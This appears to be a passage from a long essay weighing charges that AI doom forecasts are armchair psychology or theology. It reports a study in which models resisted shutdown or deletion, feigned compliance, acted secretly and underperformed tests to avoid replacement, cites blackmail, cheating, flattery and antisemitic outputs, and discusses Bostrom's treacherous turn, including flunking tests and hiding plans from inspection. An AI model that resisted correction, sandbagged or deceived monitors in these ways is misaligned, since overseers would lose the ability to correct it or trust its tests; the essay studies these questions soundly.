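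Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster tells us little about how he behaves at home. The comparison helps in judging a model's character but less in judging its danger, because an AI agent with access to email can send a real threat even while playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI may scheme or pose a grave risk, but they argue that the evidence so far can't settle the matter.

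### Tests with better controls

A November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues meets several of these objections. They put 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gave the AI a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up access to a system. They defined self-preservation as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses such a change when the person needs it, and they made no claim about what the model intended. This is close to what Dennett meant by the intentional stance. Other AI models judged the behaviour, and a separate check of the tool records established what had happened.

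The model acted to preserve itself in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those cases the change the person needed never happened. Often the model agreed to take a step and then didn't. It blocked the change in 24% of runs when it faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when it faced restrictions instead.

Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that posed the same decision but differed in who would lose out. The table gives the share of runs with the unwanted behaviour.

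| Decision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the AI itself | 7% if it will monitor another AI or a person |
| Take a knowledge test | 24% if a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% if the score has no such result |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% if only the AI is lost | 54% if a free clinic's only notes are lost too |
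| Make a cost cut | 51% if it removes the AI | 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |

Confusion about instructions doesn't easily explain the first two rows, because the task is the same and only the consequence for the AI differs. In the last two rows, concern for other people or for the work explains more than self-interest does. Someone who saw only the 54% figure might have concluded that the AI was desperate to survive.

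Whether the AI recognised the test seems to have mattered little, since telling it that it was in an evaluation reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%. A bigger weakness is that the simulated person stayed silent after handing over the decision, when a real person would probably have objected to the delay.

The results also depend on what counts as self-preservation. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed it in 61% of runs, but in 43% of those it handed the decision back to the person, which can be sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar rate, 64%, but much more often acted in secret or intervened to stop the change.

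### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training gives AI systems preferences unlike anything people want. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reproduces six pieces of evidence for "alien drives" from the online appendix to the pair's 2025 book. The six include blackmail by Claude, cheating on programming tasks, ChatGPT's excessive flattery of its users, and a period when the chatbot Grok was antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".

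Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, answer that all of this is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans.

Kutasov and colleagues present evidence that blackmail comes partly from human writing, which favours Barnett's side. But if the source is science fiction, the model may have learned how people imagine machines behave, which isn't quite a human drive. We may not need either theory to explain flattery and cheating. A system that is rewarded when users approve of its answers will tend to learn flattery, whatever its other traits.

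Yudkowsky and Soares regard a model's friendliness as weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it to imitate people and to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since he might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we have long experience of colleagues and their brains are built like ours. However, a model might also resort to blackmail because it was trained to imitate people, so by the same reasoning blackmail is weak evidence of an alien motive.

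The two theories differ most on situations far from any human example. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the strange things models do when given bizarre inputs designed to defeat their training. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a superintelligence to spend its time among such inputs. Neither side has a test of what a model would do with far greater power. Even human drives wouldn't be especially reassuring, since, as Amodei notes, some humans cause severe harm.

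### Which forecasts the charge defeats

The charge holds against anyone who infers from intelligence alone that a machine will crave power or fear death. Zhang and colleagues' results also count against that inference, since Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates of self-preservation and the smaller Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. The charge applies equally to comforting forecasts. LeCun and Zador conclude that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command", but the lack of a survival instinct does not guarantee obedience.

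The charge of armchair psychology doesn't apply to the argument that deduces a superintelligence's behaviour from its goals, because that argument assumes no human feeling. Amodei's objection is more serious. The deduction applies only to systems that pursue lasting goals fairly consistently, and present models do so only in part. That may change, since Amodei himself expects models to stay coherent for longer as people give them longer tasks.

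The experiments are not armchair psychology either. Their weakness is that they test models people can still retrain, and the results may not carry over to a system that could prevent retraining. Clearer instructions and better stories have changed how today's models behave, but nobody has been able to test whether they would change how a superintelligence behaves.

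## The charge of theology: likeness to religious ideas

If nobody can test how a superintelligence would behave, confident beliefs about it may come from something other than evidence. Many critics think these beliefs come from religion, because they have so much in common with religious ideas.

Some of the first people to notice the likeness were sympathetic to the idea of a singularity. In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's singularity, the science fiction writer David Brin placed it in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", whose followers hope to reach a higher state of being through knowledge and skill instead of prayer or good conduct. He counted Marxism, eugenics and the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s as earlier examples. Brin nevertheless thought a singularity very likely, partly because he believed weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth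 in wisdom could save humanity. His argument that "the alternative is simply too awful to accept" explains why someone might hope for a singularity, but gives no reason to expect one.

In the same symposium, the Australian writer Damien Broderick admitted that people had heard such prophecies before, in religious accounts of the End Time and the Rapture. He thought the difference was that science might deliver in this world what religions had promised in another.

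### God, the last days, salvation and prophets

The most obvious likeness is to God. In the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence a religion that even committed atheists can accept, because they imagine building something just like God rather than starting with a belief in him. He described this AI as knowing everything, able to do anything, and either kind or the Devil.

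The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He argued that the idea of a superhuman AI rests on assumptions without evidence, such as that intelligence can grow without limit. He reasoned that temperature and speed are finite, so intelligence probably is too, and for all we know its limit is close to the human level. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an infinite mind, but a superintelligence only has to be far more intelligent than people, and most forecasters accept that physics would limit it.

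Kelly also denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person can do, yet nobody thinks squirrels are cleverer than people. Bostrom's definition survives this objection because it compares abilities field by field. But it requires one system to lead in practically every field, which Kelly expects will never happen.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison between predictions about intelligent machines and religious ideas about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writing about the last days. The religious authors felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in it. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*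 (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes the same pattern in the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both are frustrated that biological minds learn slowly and die. They expect intelligent machines to spread across the universe, and people to join them by uploading their minds into computers. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is destroyed, and in the books on robotics, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

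The pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, but it fits Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals much less well, since that argument doesn't require anyone to dislike having a body or to receive a new one. Ruby Thelot's essay *The AI Apocalypse* (February 2026) extends the comparison to forecasters of doom, whose story includes the catastrophe but usually has no heaven for the faithful.

Other forecasts do include salvation. Cegłowski lists four ways a superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. It could keep their bodies young, scan their brains into a computer, reconstruct the dead from other people's memories, or, if we already live in a simulation, restore them from a backup.

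In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School sees an "if" clause in both religious prophecy and warnings of AI doom. In religious prophecy, some people will be spared if they are faithful, and in the AI version, they will be spared if developers give AI human values. But a flood warning has an "if" clause too, since people will be safe if they leave town in time. The religious version is distinctive because a person's own faith decides their fate, whereas a superintelligence that wiped out humanity would also kill those who had warned about it.

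*Future of AI 5* (2016) parodies a faith called "Singularism", which has prophets and its own Day of Judgment. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan makes a more serious accusation, that the loudest prophets are the people building the technology, and that warning of a godlike machine makes them seem indispensable and attracts investment. This is a reason to check what AI companies say about their products. The accusation applies less directly to academics, though O'Sullivan notes that donors who share these concerns about superintelligence have paid for much of the research.

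O'Sullivan also compares the theory itself to medieval theology, calling it "brilliant and intricate" but disconnected from how people develop AI. He concedes that it clarified questions about control and long-term risk that later proved useful for policy.

### Anselm's proof and the intelligence explosion

In the 11th century, St Anselm of Canterbury argued that God's existence follows from what God is. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang summarises the proof in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (Chiang, 2021):

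1. God is, by definition, the greatest being we can imagine.
2. A God who doesn't exist is less great than one who does.
3. So God exists.

Critics answer that nobody can bring something into existence by defining it. Chiang thinks that Good's argument from 1965 has a similar fault:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
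3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Chiang is right that both arguments depend heavily on their opening definitions, but they reach different kinds of conclusion. Anselm concludes that God exists, whereas Good concludes only what an ultraintelligent machine could do if somebody built one. A monk called Gaunilo objected that Anselm's reasoning would also prove the existence of a perfect island. That objection doesn't apply to Good, because he didn't infer from his definition that the machine would exist. He had separate grounds for expecting people to build one, though he wrongly thought they would probably do so in the twentieth century.

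The comparison does more damage to the last step, from better machines to an intelligence explosion. Chiang imagines a person with an IQ of 300 who can raise other people's IQs, but only to 200. That would be an amazing achievement, but the process would stop there.

This example doesn't quite fit Good's machine, because people would have built it. If it was the best machine they could build, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a better one, unless no better machine is possible. Its successor would be a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies. But the definition doesn't fix the size of the improvements. Suppose the machine scores 300 and its successors gain 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none reaches 400. Good's argument therefore also needs a premise about how quickly the gains shrink, which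 no definition can supply.

Chiang also offers evidence on this question from compilers, which are programs that translate code written by people into instructions a computer can run. A programmer who writes a better compiler can use it to compile its own code, which makes the compiler run faster. Compiling it again produces an identical copy. But a compiler never redesigns the code it translates, so the example shows only that one kind of self-improvement stops after a single round.

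Chiang also imagines an AI as capable as an average programmer but a hundred times faster. If the programmer writes a thousand lines of code a day, the AI would write about 36 million in a year, close to the 45 million in Windows XP. Chiang doubts that it would invent a smarter AI, because breakthroughs usually need many people building on one another's work. Francis Crick and James Watson, for example, discovered the structure of DNA but made none of the later breakthroughs in DNA research. Chiang accepts that a whole civilisation of AIs might produce an intelligence explosion, but thinks it would probably cost too much.

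These arguments concern causes and costs, which Anselm's critics never needed to discuss, and they can go out of date. Chiang doubted how far anyone could optimise a program for every kind of problem, and his examples of AI were programs that play chess or *Jeopardy!*. Language models such as Claude now write programs, essays and mathematical proofs, so a single system can handle many kinds of problem. Chiang says he hasn't shown that an intelligence explosion is impossible, only that Good's argument doesn't give enough reason to expect one.

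### Pascal's wager and enormous stakes

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone who is unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. As The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* explains, a believer who is wrong loses nothing, while an unbeliever who is wrong may go to hell. If *p* is the probability that God exists, and believing has some finite cost *c*, then

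expected gain = *p* × ∞ − *c* = ∞.

The answer is the same whether *p* is one half or one in a trillion, so evidence makes no difference unless it reduces *p* to exactly zero.

Cegłowski complains that people worried about AI also multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. Suppose 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives on average, which seems to outweigh almost anything else a person could do.

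The numbers here are finite, so evidence can change the answer. If the money for a project could save 1,000 lives elsewhere, the project must reduce the risk by at least 1,000 divided by the number of lives at stake.

| Lives at stake | Smallest reduction in risk that is worth the cost |
|---|---|
| 8 billion, roughly the people alive today | 1 in 8 million |
| 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people | 1 in 10 trillion |
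| Infinite value, as in Pascal's wager | Any reduction at all |

People weigh risks of one in several million, for example when they regulate air travel. But nobody can tell whether a project reduces a risk by one in 10 trillion or not at all, so an argument that relies on stakes large enough to make such a tiny reduction matter is in practice very close to Pascal's wager.

A traditional objection to Pascal is that some other god might punish people for making his bet. Work on AI risk could backfire too. Johnson notes that Tim Berners-Lee said his work on the internet was inspired by an Arthur C. Clarke story in which a telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. Someone who can only guess at a tiny chance of helping and a tiny chance of doing harm doesn't know which is larger. But they can look for evidence about the effects of warnings and research, whereas Pascal's gambler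 can't investigate which god is in charge.

The wager also rewards belief itself, but believing in a superintelligence would not make it safer. An engineer who thought the whole idea was nonsense could still make a system safer.

Cegłowski and Kelly both accept some reasoning about unlikely disasters. Cegłowski's talk opens with physicists in 1945 checking whether the first atomic test could set off a runaway reaction in atmospheric nitrogen. He calls this "a legitimate concern", and says they could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Kelly compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which he says deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern climate policy or city planning. So their disagreement with the forecasters is partly about how good the estimates are and how much attention they deserve. The comparison with Pascal doesn't apply to someone like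 Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is almost certain.

The charge applies best to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on an internet forum in 2010. The basilisk is a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. Like Pascal's God, it treats people according to how they responded to the idea of it. The anthropologist Beth Singler discusses its debt to older religious arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* and regards it as "implicit religion". Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* quotes her remark that an "explicitly secular community" was adopting religious categories and stories. The argument is weaker than Pascal's in one respect, because once the superintelligence exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped. On an ordinary understanding of cause and effect, it therefore has no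 reason to punish them.

### Positive and negative theology

Theologians have disagreed for centuries about how much anyone can say about God. Positive theology describes what God is like and what he wants. Negative theology is the view that God is so unlike everything else that people can say only what he is not. For example, the 12th-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides thought it safer to say that God is not ignorant than that he knows things.

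Detailed accounts of what a superintelligence would want resemble positive theology, and the claim that it is completely unknowable resembles negative theology. Someone who dismisses the forecasts as theology but insists that nobody can know anything about a superintelligence is therefore open to the same objection.

In 1998 Broderick quoted the futurist Anders Sandberg, who distinguished three ideas of the singularity. In one, progress eventually slows down. In another, people can't foresee what lies beyond a certain date. In the last, which Sandberg called the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable. He thought this version the most dangerous because it overwhelms people and makes them feel helpless. He complained that many discussions stop at "we cannot predict anything", just as believers can end an inquiry by calling something God's will.

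Sandberg was right that the phrase can be an excuse to stop thinking, but some people who use it have arguments. Yampolskiy, for one, offers a proof, which deserves an answer whether or not its conclusion sounds religious. The proof concerns an agent's exact decisions, so people can accept it and still predict outcomes or tendencies. Maimonides similarly allowed people to describe what God does, though not what God is in himself.

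Negative theologians also had a reason for refusing to say what God is, and it doesn't apply to machines. Maimonides held that God is not physical and has no parts. A superintelligence would be a physical system that people built, or that came from something they built, so engineers would know at least some facts about it.

### What a resemblance can prove

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from a hot, dense early universe, which convinced most physicists that the theory was broadly right, even though it still sounded like Genesis.

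Cegłowski himself gives another example. Alchemists believed they could turn base metals into gold, and nuclear physicists can now do it, although the gold is radioactive. He tells the story to suggest that we understand minds as poorly as the alchemists understood matter, but it also shows that an idea that sounds mystical can be partly true.

A likeness to religion can still be a warning sign. Cegłowski imagines visitors in strange robes who say a UFO is coming and have an answer to every objection. He would still distrust them because everything else about them suggests a cult. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is likewise suspicious of AI predictions because the excitement around them is so intense. Such suspicion makes sense if most similar groups have been wrong, but that depends on choosing the right groups for comparison. Climate scientists also warn of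 disaster and urge people to change their ways. Of 17 older climate projections, ten closely matched the warming that followed, and the UFO group has no such record.

A more careful version of the charge is a debunking argument. Supporters of a belief would hold it whatever the evidence, so their confidence is weak evidence that it is true, though this doesn't show that it is false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. A writer who follows the evidence has an 80% chance of accepting it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Learning that she accepts it should raise our own probability from 50% to 80%. Another writer badly wants the claim to be true and has a 90% chance of accepting it either way, so learning that he accepts it should leave us at 50%. If we can't tell which kind of writer we are reading, and both are equally common, learning that the writer accepts the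 claim should raise our probability to about 61%.

Debunking can therefore cancel the support that a person's confidence gives to a claim, but it can't make the claim less likely than it was before they spoke. It also has no effect on reasoning that readers can check for themselves. Turner and colleagues' theorem about rearranging an agent's values would be just as valid if they had hoped for the result. Debunking matters much more for a bare estimate, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe, because readers have to rely on the forecaster's judgement.

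A critic needs evidence of a motive to use the argument fairly. People who expect a superintelligence to save them from death have an obvious one. It is less obvious why anyone would want to believe that everyone will die. Johnson points out, though, that some religious believers find the end of the world reassuring because it shows that they are on the side of a powerful God. People can also have motives for disbelief. Most would rather not be in danger, and many would like to think that no machine could match a human mind.

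### The accusation of fideism

A fideist believes something on faith, without proof or evidence. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, apply this label to people who expect the singularity, in which machines surpass human intelligence and then improve themselves. In 2012 they developed the argument in a book chapter with Paul Bello. They start with beliefs about events that are weighty, unseen and far away in time. Their main example is the miracles of Christianity. A person could support such a belief with a strict proof or with observations. They find neither for the singularity. They conclude that people who expect it do so on faith, not that it won't happen. They add that even in religion, thinkers such as Descartes, Leibniz and Pascal regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking.

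One premise they question is the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that people will eventually build human-level AI if nothing prevents it. They suggest that human minds might, for example, be able to carry out computations that no ordinary computer could, even with unlimited time and memory. If so, AI that runs on ordinary computers would never fully match human minds.

The futurist Michael Anissimov replied in the same volume that decades of brain research have found no sign of such powers. He suspected that people assume humans are special and then look for arguments, which is a debunking argument in the opposite direction. Vinge replied that pure proof is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for future technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. He didn't mind if some of them had a little faith, since without it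 entrepreneurs would fail less often but also invent less.

Vinge and Anissimov have the stronger argument. The example of superhuman computation shows that Chalmers's premise could be false, but a belief can be reasonable without being certain. For example, a gardener who plants bulbs in October can't prove that spring will come, but she doesn't need faith to expect it.

Evidence has also arrived since 2012. Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed a milestone, a machine that could write a program from a simple function stated in standard mathematical notation. Vinge thought this was already possible, and language models now write programs from descriptions in ordinary English. People who expect a superintelligence can now cite this progress as evidence, though it doesn't show that one is coming. The charge of fideism is harder to answer for beliefs about a superintelligence's goals, because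 progress in programming is not evidence about those.

### Religious writers on the comparison

People who study or practise religion often accept the comparison without treating it as an insult. In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Singler told Brickell that "religion" should not be "a dirty word". In her view, people who refuse to apply it to AI miss a chance to examine their own stories and rituals, and ignore thousands of years of conversation about the same questions. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011, updated May 2026), Cannon holds that the singularity is compatible with religious views but is not itself a religion.

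*Religion And Rogue AI* (religionprof, 2026) is less concerned that AI will rebel than that people will treat "the work of their hands as divine". This is idolatry in older religious language, and it would be a mistake even if every forecast about superintelligence were correct.

*Made In Our Own Image* (Levenstrong, 2026) borrows the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach's 1841 argument against Christianity. Feuerbach thought that people took human qualities, magnified them to infinity and worshipped the result as God. Levenstrong, a churchgoer, thinks engineers are about to do the same with a machine built from human writing. He thinks calling AI an image of humanity lowers its status, because an image is less than the original. The argument works better against worshipping AI than against forecasting its behaviour. A model trained on human writing does pick up human traits, so expecting some of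 them isn't always projection.

Johnson judges ideas about the end of the world by their effect on the present. "Apocalypse" comes from Greek words for uncovering, and he thinks many predictions of the end are attempts to reveal a hidden truth about the present world. Stories of AI killing everyone can reveal that the pursuit of profit has become disconnected from human welfare, or persuade investors that the technology is powerful and worth buying. He thinks the best religious thought about the end of the world helps people act responsibly now, and he would like moral thinking about AI to do the same.

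## The charge of theology: claims no evidence could count against

Critics of theology say that its supporters let nothing count against it, and a belief without religious imagery can have the same fault. *Theology & Falsification*, a short philosophical paper by Flew from 1950, illustrates this with two explorers who find a jungle clearing where flowers grow among weeds. One believes a gardener looks after it. They keep watch, but nobody comes. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, and still find no one. The believer decides the gardener must be invisible, odourless and immune to electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

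Flew thought religious claims often die in this way, by "a thousand qualifications", and asked believers what would have to happen for them to change their minds. He was asking whether their claims were falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against them. People who warn about superintelligence face the same question. If they treat an AI's bad behaviour as a sign of danger and its good behaviour as a possible trick, it is unclear what would reassure them.

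### How sceptical theists answer the problem of evil

The philosopher John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, worked out the comparison in detail. He writes that he sympathises with people who worry about AI and wants to "debug" their argument. He starts with an old argument against the existence of God:

1. If God exists, he permits an evil only if that is necessary for some greater good.
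2. Some evils don't seem necessary for any greater good. The philosopher William Rowe's example is a young deer that dies in a forest fire with nobody there to see it.
3. So some evils probably aren't necessary for any greater good.
4. So God probably doesn't exist.

Sceptical theists reject the step from 2 to 3. They hold that even when an evil seems pointless, humans know too little to conclude that God has no reason for allowing it.

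The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains the principle behind this with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and announces that it is free of germs. The needle would look the same if it were covered in them, so his looking proves nothing. Failing to see something is good evidence that it isn't there only if you would probably have seen it if it were. Sceptical theists think that someone looking for God's reasons is like the doctor, or like a baby trying to judge its parents' plans. *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA*, which examines the principle mathematically, accepts part of this defence, namely that if we wouldn't expect to know God's reasons, our failure to find them is not strong evidence against his existence.

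Critics reply that this doubt is hard to limit. If God may have unknown reasons for permitting anything, he may also have unknown reasons for deceiving people. According to Jonback's *Why Skeptical Theists*, the philosopher Ian Wilks argues that this would cast doubt even on astronomy, because God might have made the Sun orbit the Earth and, for some unknown purpose, filled the world with evidence that it doesn't.

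Critics also make a moral version of the objection. Suppose a woman finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If she thinks the child's suffering may be necessary for some greater good, she seems to have no clear reason to help. The critics consider this conclusion unacceptable and argue that sceptical theists should therefore give up the principle that leads to it. Some sceptical theists answer that God has commanded people to prevent suffering, but this assumes that he is telling the truth about what he wants.

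### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered trying to make AI safe by keeping a new AI in a sealed environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it always behaved well. He objected that an AI with hostile goals could work out that it had to behave well to be released. He used the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

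Bostrom described several forms this could take. An AI might hide its abilities and "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests". If programmers monitored its internal workings, it might notice and adjust its thinking. It might even let them shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

Danaher argues that Bostrom is making the same move as the sceptical theists.

| | Problem of evil | Testing an AI |
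|---|---|---|
| What people observe | An evil seems pointless | An AI seems friendly |
| What they want to infer | It is pointless | It is friendly |
| Why they may not infer it | God may have reasons they can't see | The AI may have plans they can't see |

He then poses a dilemma. One possibility is that the treacherous turn reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity. If any AI might be pretending, people should distrust all of them, including existing ones. Danaher suggested in 2015 that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might be biding its time. He compared this to David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone rightly ignores in daily life. On this view, Bostrom should drop or revise the idea, and engineers should keep relying on careful tests.

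Alternatively, Bostrom may be right to take such scenarios seriously, but then he should be more worried than he is. People should then stop all AI research and hope that no system has already begun to deceive them. The benefits of AI would be no comfort, since a system might provide them for years as part of a longer plan. Danaher does not choose between the two possibilities. He thinks those debating the issue first have to settle how likely a scenario must be before it deserves attention.

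In a later summary on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher reports the researcher Kaj Sotala's objection that people know enough about how existing systems work to be fairly sure that none has passed this threshold. Danaher conceded that he had pushed the point too far, but he still suspects that nobody knows what to look for. Sotala's objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because researchers understand the inner workings of large language models much less well than those of a program like Watson.

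### Where the comparison breaks down

Sceptical theists say only that God may have a reason nobody can think of. Bostrom gives the AI an ordinary reason for behaving well, which is to win our trust, just as a burglar posing as a house buyer is polite to the owners. Hume's doubt applies equally to every inference from past experience, including those about things with no motives, such as the sun. So a person can accept the treacherous turn without doubting every such inference, which makes the charge of absurdity weaker than it looks.

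The example of the doctor's needle shows what is wrong with the other half of the dilemma. The doctor learns nothing by looking at the needle with the naked eye, but he could put it under a microscope. Researchers likewise have several ways to examine an AI, whereas nobody has a way to examine God.

Researchers can inspect a model's internal workings while it runs, and change them. In Amodei's example, a model behaved worse after researchers altered it to think that nobody was evaluating it. They can also put a thousand copies of a model in a thousand different situations, some of which seem to offer a chance to escape, without letting any copy know what happened to the others. Theologians can't run experiments like these, because they can't rerun the world with one thing changed.

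Researchers can also compare an AI with weaker versions of itself. God is supposed to have always known everything, but an AI that deceives people skilfully will probably have done it clumsily first. Bostrom thinks an AI may succeed in hiding the idea of deceiving people only a moment after first having it. But developers who save versions of a model during training can study that moment later.

These advantages may shrink as AI systems improve. S.K., in a point-by-point commentary on the debate posted to the forum LessWrong, argues that current models can probably detect when people are testing them, and that future ones are unlikely to be mistaken about whether they could take over. If so, they would not act on a fake chance to escape. Using copies also has a weakness, because if one copy would detect a test, the others probably would too.

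Danaher notes that the AI case is worse than the theological one in one respect. If God made everything, everything people see is some evidence of what he wants, but an AI in a sealed environment shows only how it behaves there. That is true, though the researchers choose the environment and can change it.

### How much a passed test is worth

Whether good behaviour is evidence of safety is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose an AI is either benign or deceptive. Each time it passes a test, the odds that it is benign change as follows:

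new odds = old odds × P(pass if benign) / P(pass if deceptive)

If a benign system passes a test 99% of the time and a deceptive one 98%, each pass multiplies the odds that a system is benign by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102, and 100 independent passes multiply them by about 2.8. If the deceptive system passes only 80% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by about 1.24, and 20 independent passes multiply them by about 71.

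The last column of the table shows the result for someone who starts by thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely.

| Benign system passes | Deceptive system passes | Passes in a row | Odds of benign multiply by | Probability that it is benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | Any number | 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 98% | 100 | 2.8 | 73% |
| 99% | 80% | 20 | 71 | 99% |

About 420 passes of the weak test would provide as much evidence as 20 passes of the better one, so the quality of a test matters far more than the number of repetitions. The first row describes the doctor looking at his needle, and it would also describe the treacherous turn if deception were perfect.

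The same arithmetic limits what a pessimist can say. If a system failing a test would make her more worried, its passing must make her at least slightly less worried. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is deceptive, and gives it the weak test. If the system fails, her estimate should rise to 33%, because a deceptive system is twice as likely to fail. If it passes, her estimate should fall to 19.8%. It is reasonable for her to react much more strongly to a failure than to a pass, but not to count failures as evidence of danger and passes as no evidence at all.

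### Why repeated tests may add little

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, so that a deceptive system that has passed 19 is no more likely than before to pass the next. Real tests are rarely independent, because a system that recognises one test as a test will probably recognise similar ones.

Suppose half of all deceptive systems can recognise the tests, and these pass 99% of the time, just as benign systems do. The other half pass 80% of the time. The chance of 20 passes in a row is then:

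- 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, for a benign system;
- ½ × 0.99<sup>20</sup> + ½ × 0.80<sup>20</sup>, or about 41%, for a deceptive one.

So 20 passes multiply the odds that the AI is benign by about 2, not 71. A million more passes would not help, because they can rule out only deceptive AIs that don't recognise the tests.

Philosophers have found the same pattern in arguments about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection to the idea that each apparently pointless evil is a little more evidence against him. According to the objection, the first few may rule out a God who always explains himself, but further examples don't count against a God who usually keeps his reasons private. The encyclopedia compares this to the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Sunrises and sunsets rule out the version in which one side of the Earth always faces the Sun, but no number of them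 counts against the version in which the Earth also spins.

A different kind of test would help. Suppose researchers could inspect a system's internal workings with a test that clears 95% of benign systems but only 50% of deceptive ones, including those that recognise ordinary tests. One clean result would multiply the odds that the system is benign by 1.9, almost as much as all 20 behavioural tests together.

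Bostrom anticipated such inspections and replied that a clever enough AI might disguise its plans as some innocent process. This begins to resemble the gardener who escapes first the watchers, then the fence and then the dogs. But evading each new kind of test requires more of the AI. Far fewer systems could hide their thoughts from someone reading them than might be polite to people who can switch them off. Each time an AI passes a new kind of test, it should therefore become less probable that the AI is being deceptive. A forecaster who adds the qualifications but stays just as confident is making the mistake Flew described.

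### "More theology than science"

In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues brought a broader version of the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. They explain that by "theological" they don't mean false, or even that the pair sound religious. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because it comes from observations, however badly people interpret them. Their complaint is about method, and they give these criteria:

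- the work is untestable;
- it consists of elaborate theories about ideal, immensely powerful beings that don't exist;
- it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning instead of observation;
- it explains its concepts through parables and metaphors, and seldom defines them precisely;
- it serves a conclusion about the end of the world, in which humanity either solves the problem completely or dies.

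The complaint that superintelligence doesn't exist yet is one of the weaker ones. Engineers study reactors that nobody has built, physicists reason about ideal gases, and Barnett and colleagues are themselves forecasting powerful machines that don't exist yet. The complaint about parables is fair, and even S.K., who defends the book, calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk. But it is about how the pair write, and other people have stated parts of the same argument precisely, as Turner and colleagues did with their definition of power.

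The serious form of the charge is that the work is untestable. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, and don't demand that anyone produce a hostile superintelligence. They think the theory would naturally predict that current AIs plot to kill everyone. Yet millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in training and often with new tools, and they rarely if ever catch one doing so. S.K. replies that current models couldn't take over or survive without people, so they would gain nothing by trying.

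If S.K. is right, the absence of plots is about equally likely whether or not AI systems have dangerous goals, so it is weak evidence either way. That is a reasonable answer, but it means Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss the same systems' good behaviour as irrelevant while counting their bad behaviour as strong confirmation, unless they can explain why a system with nothing to gain would misbehave.

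### Whether the rival forecast is any easier to test

Some defenders of the pessimists reply that the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to optimists. If an optimist and a pessimist expect exactly the same things until a superintelligence arrives, no earlier observation can favour either forecast. The charge then gives no reason to prefer the optimist's forecast.

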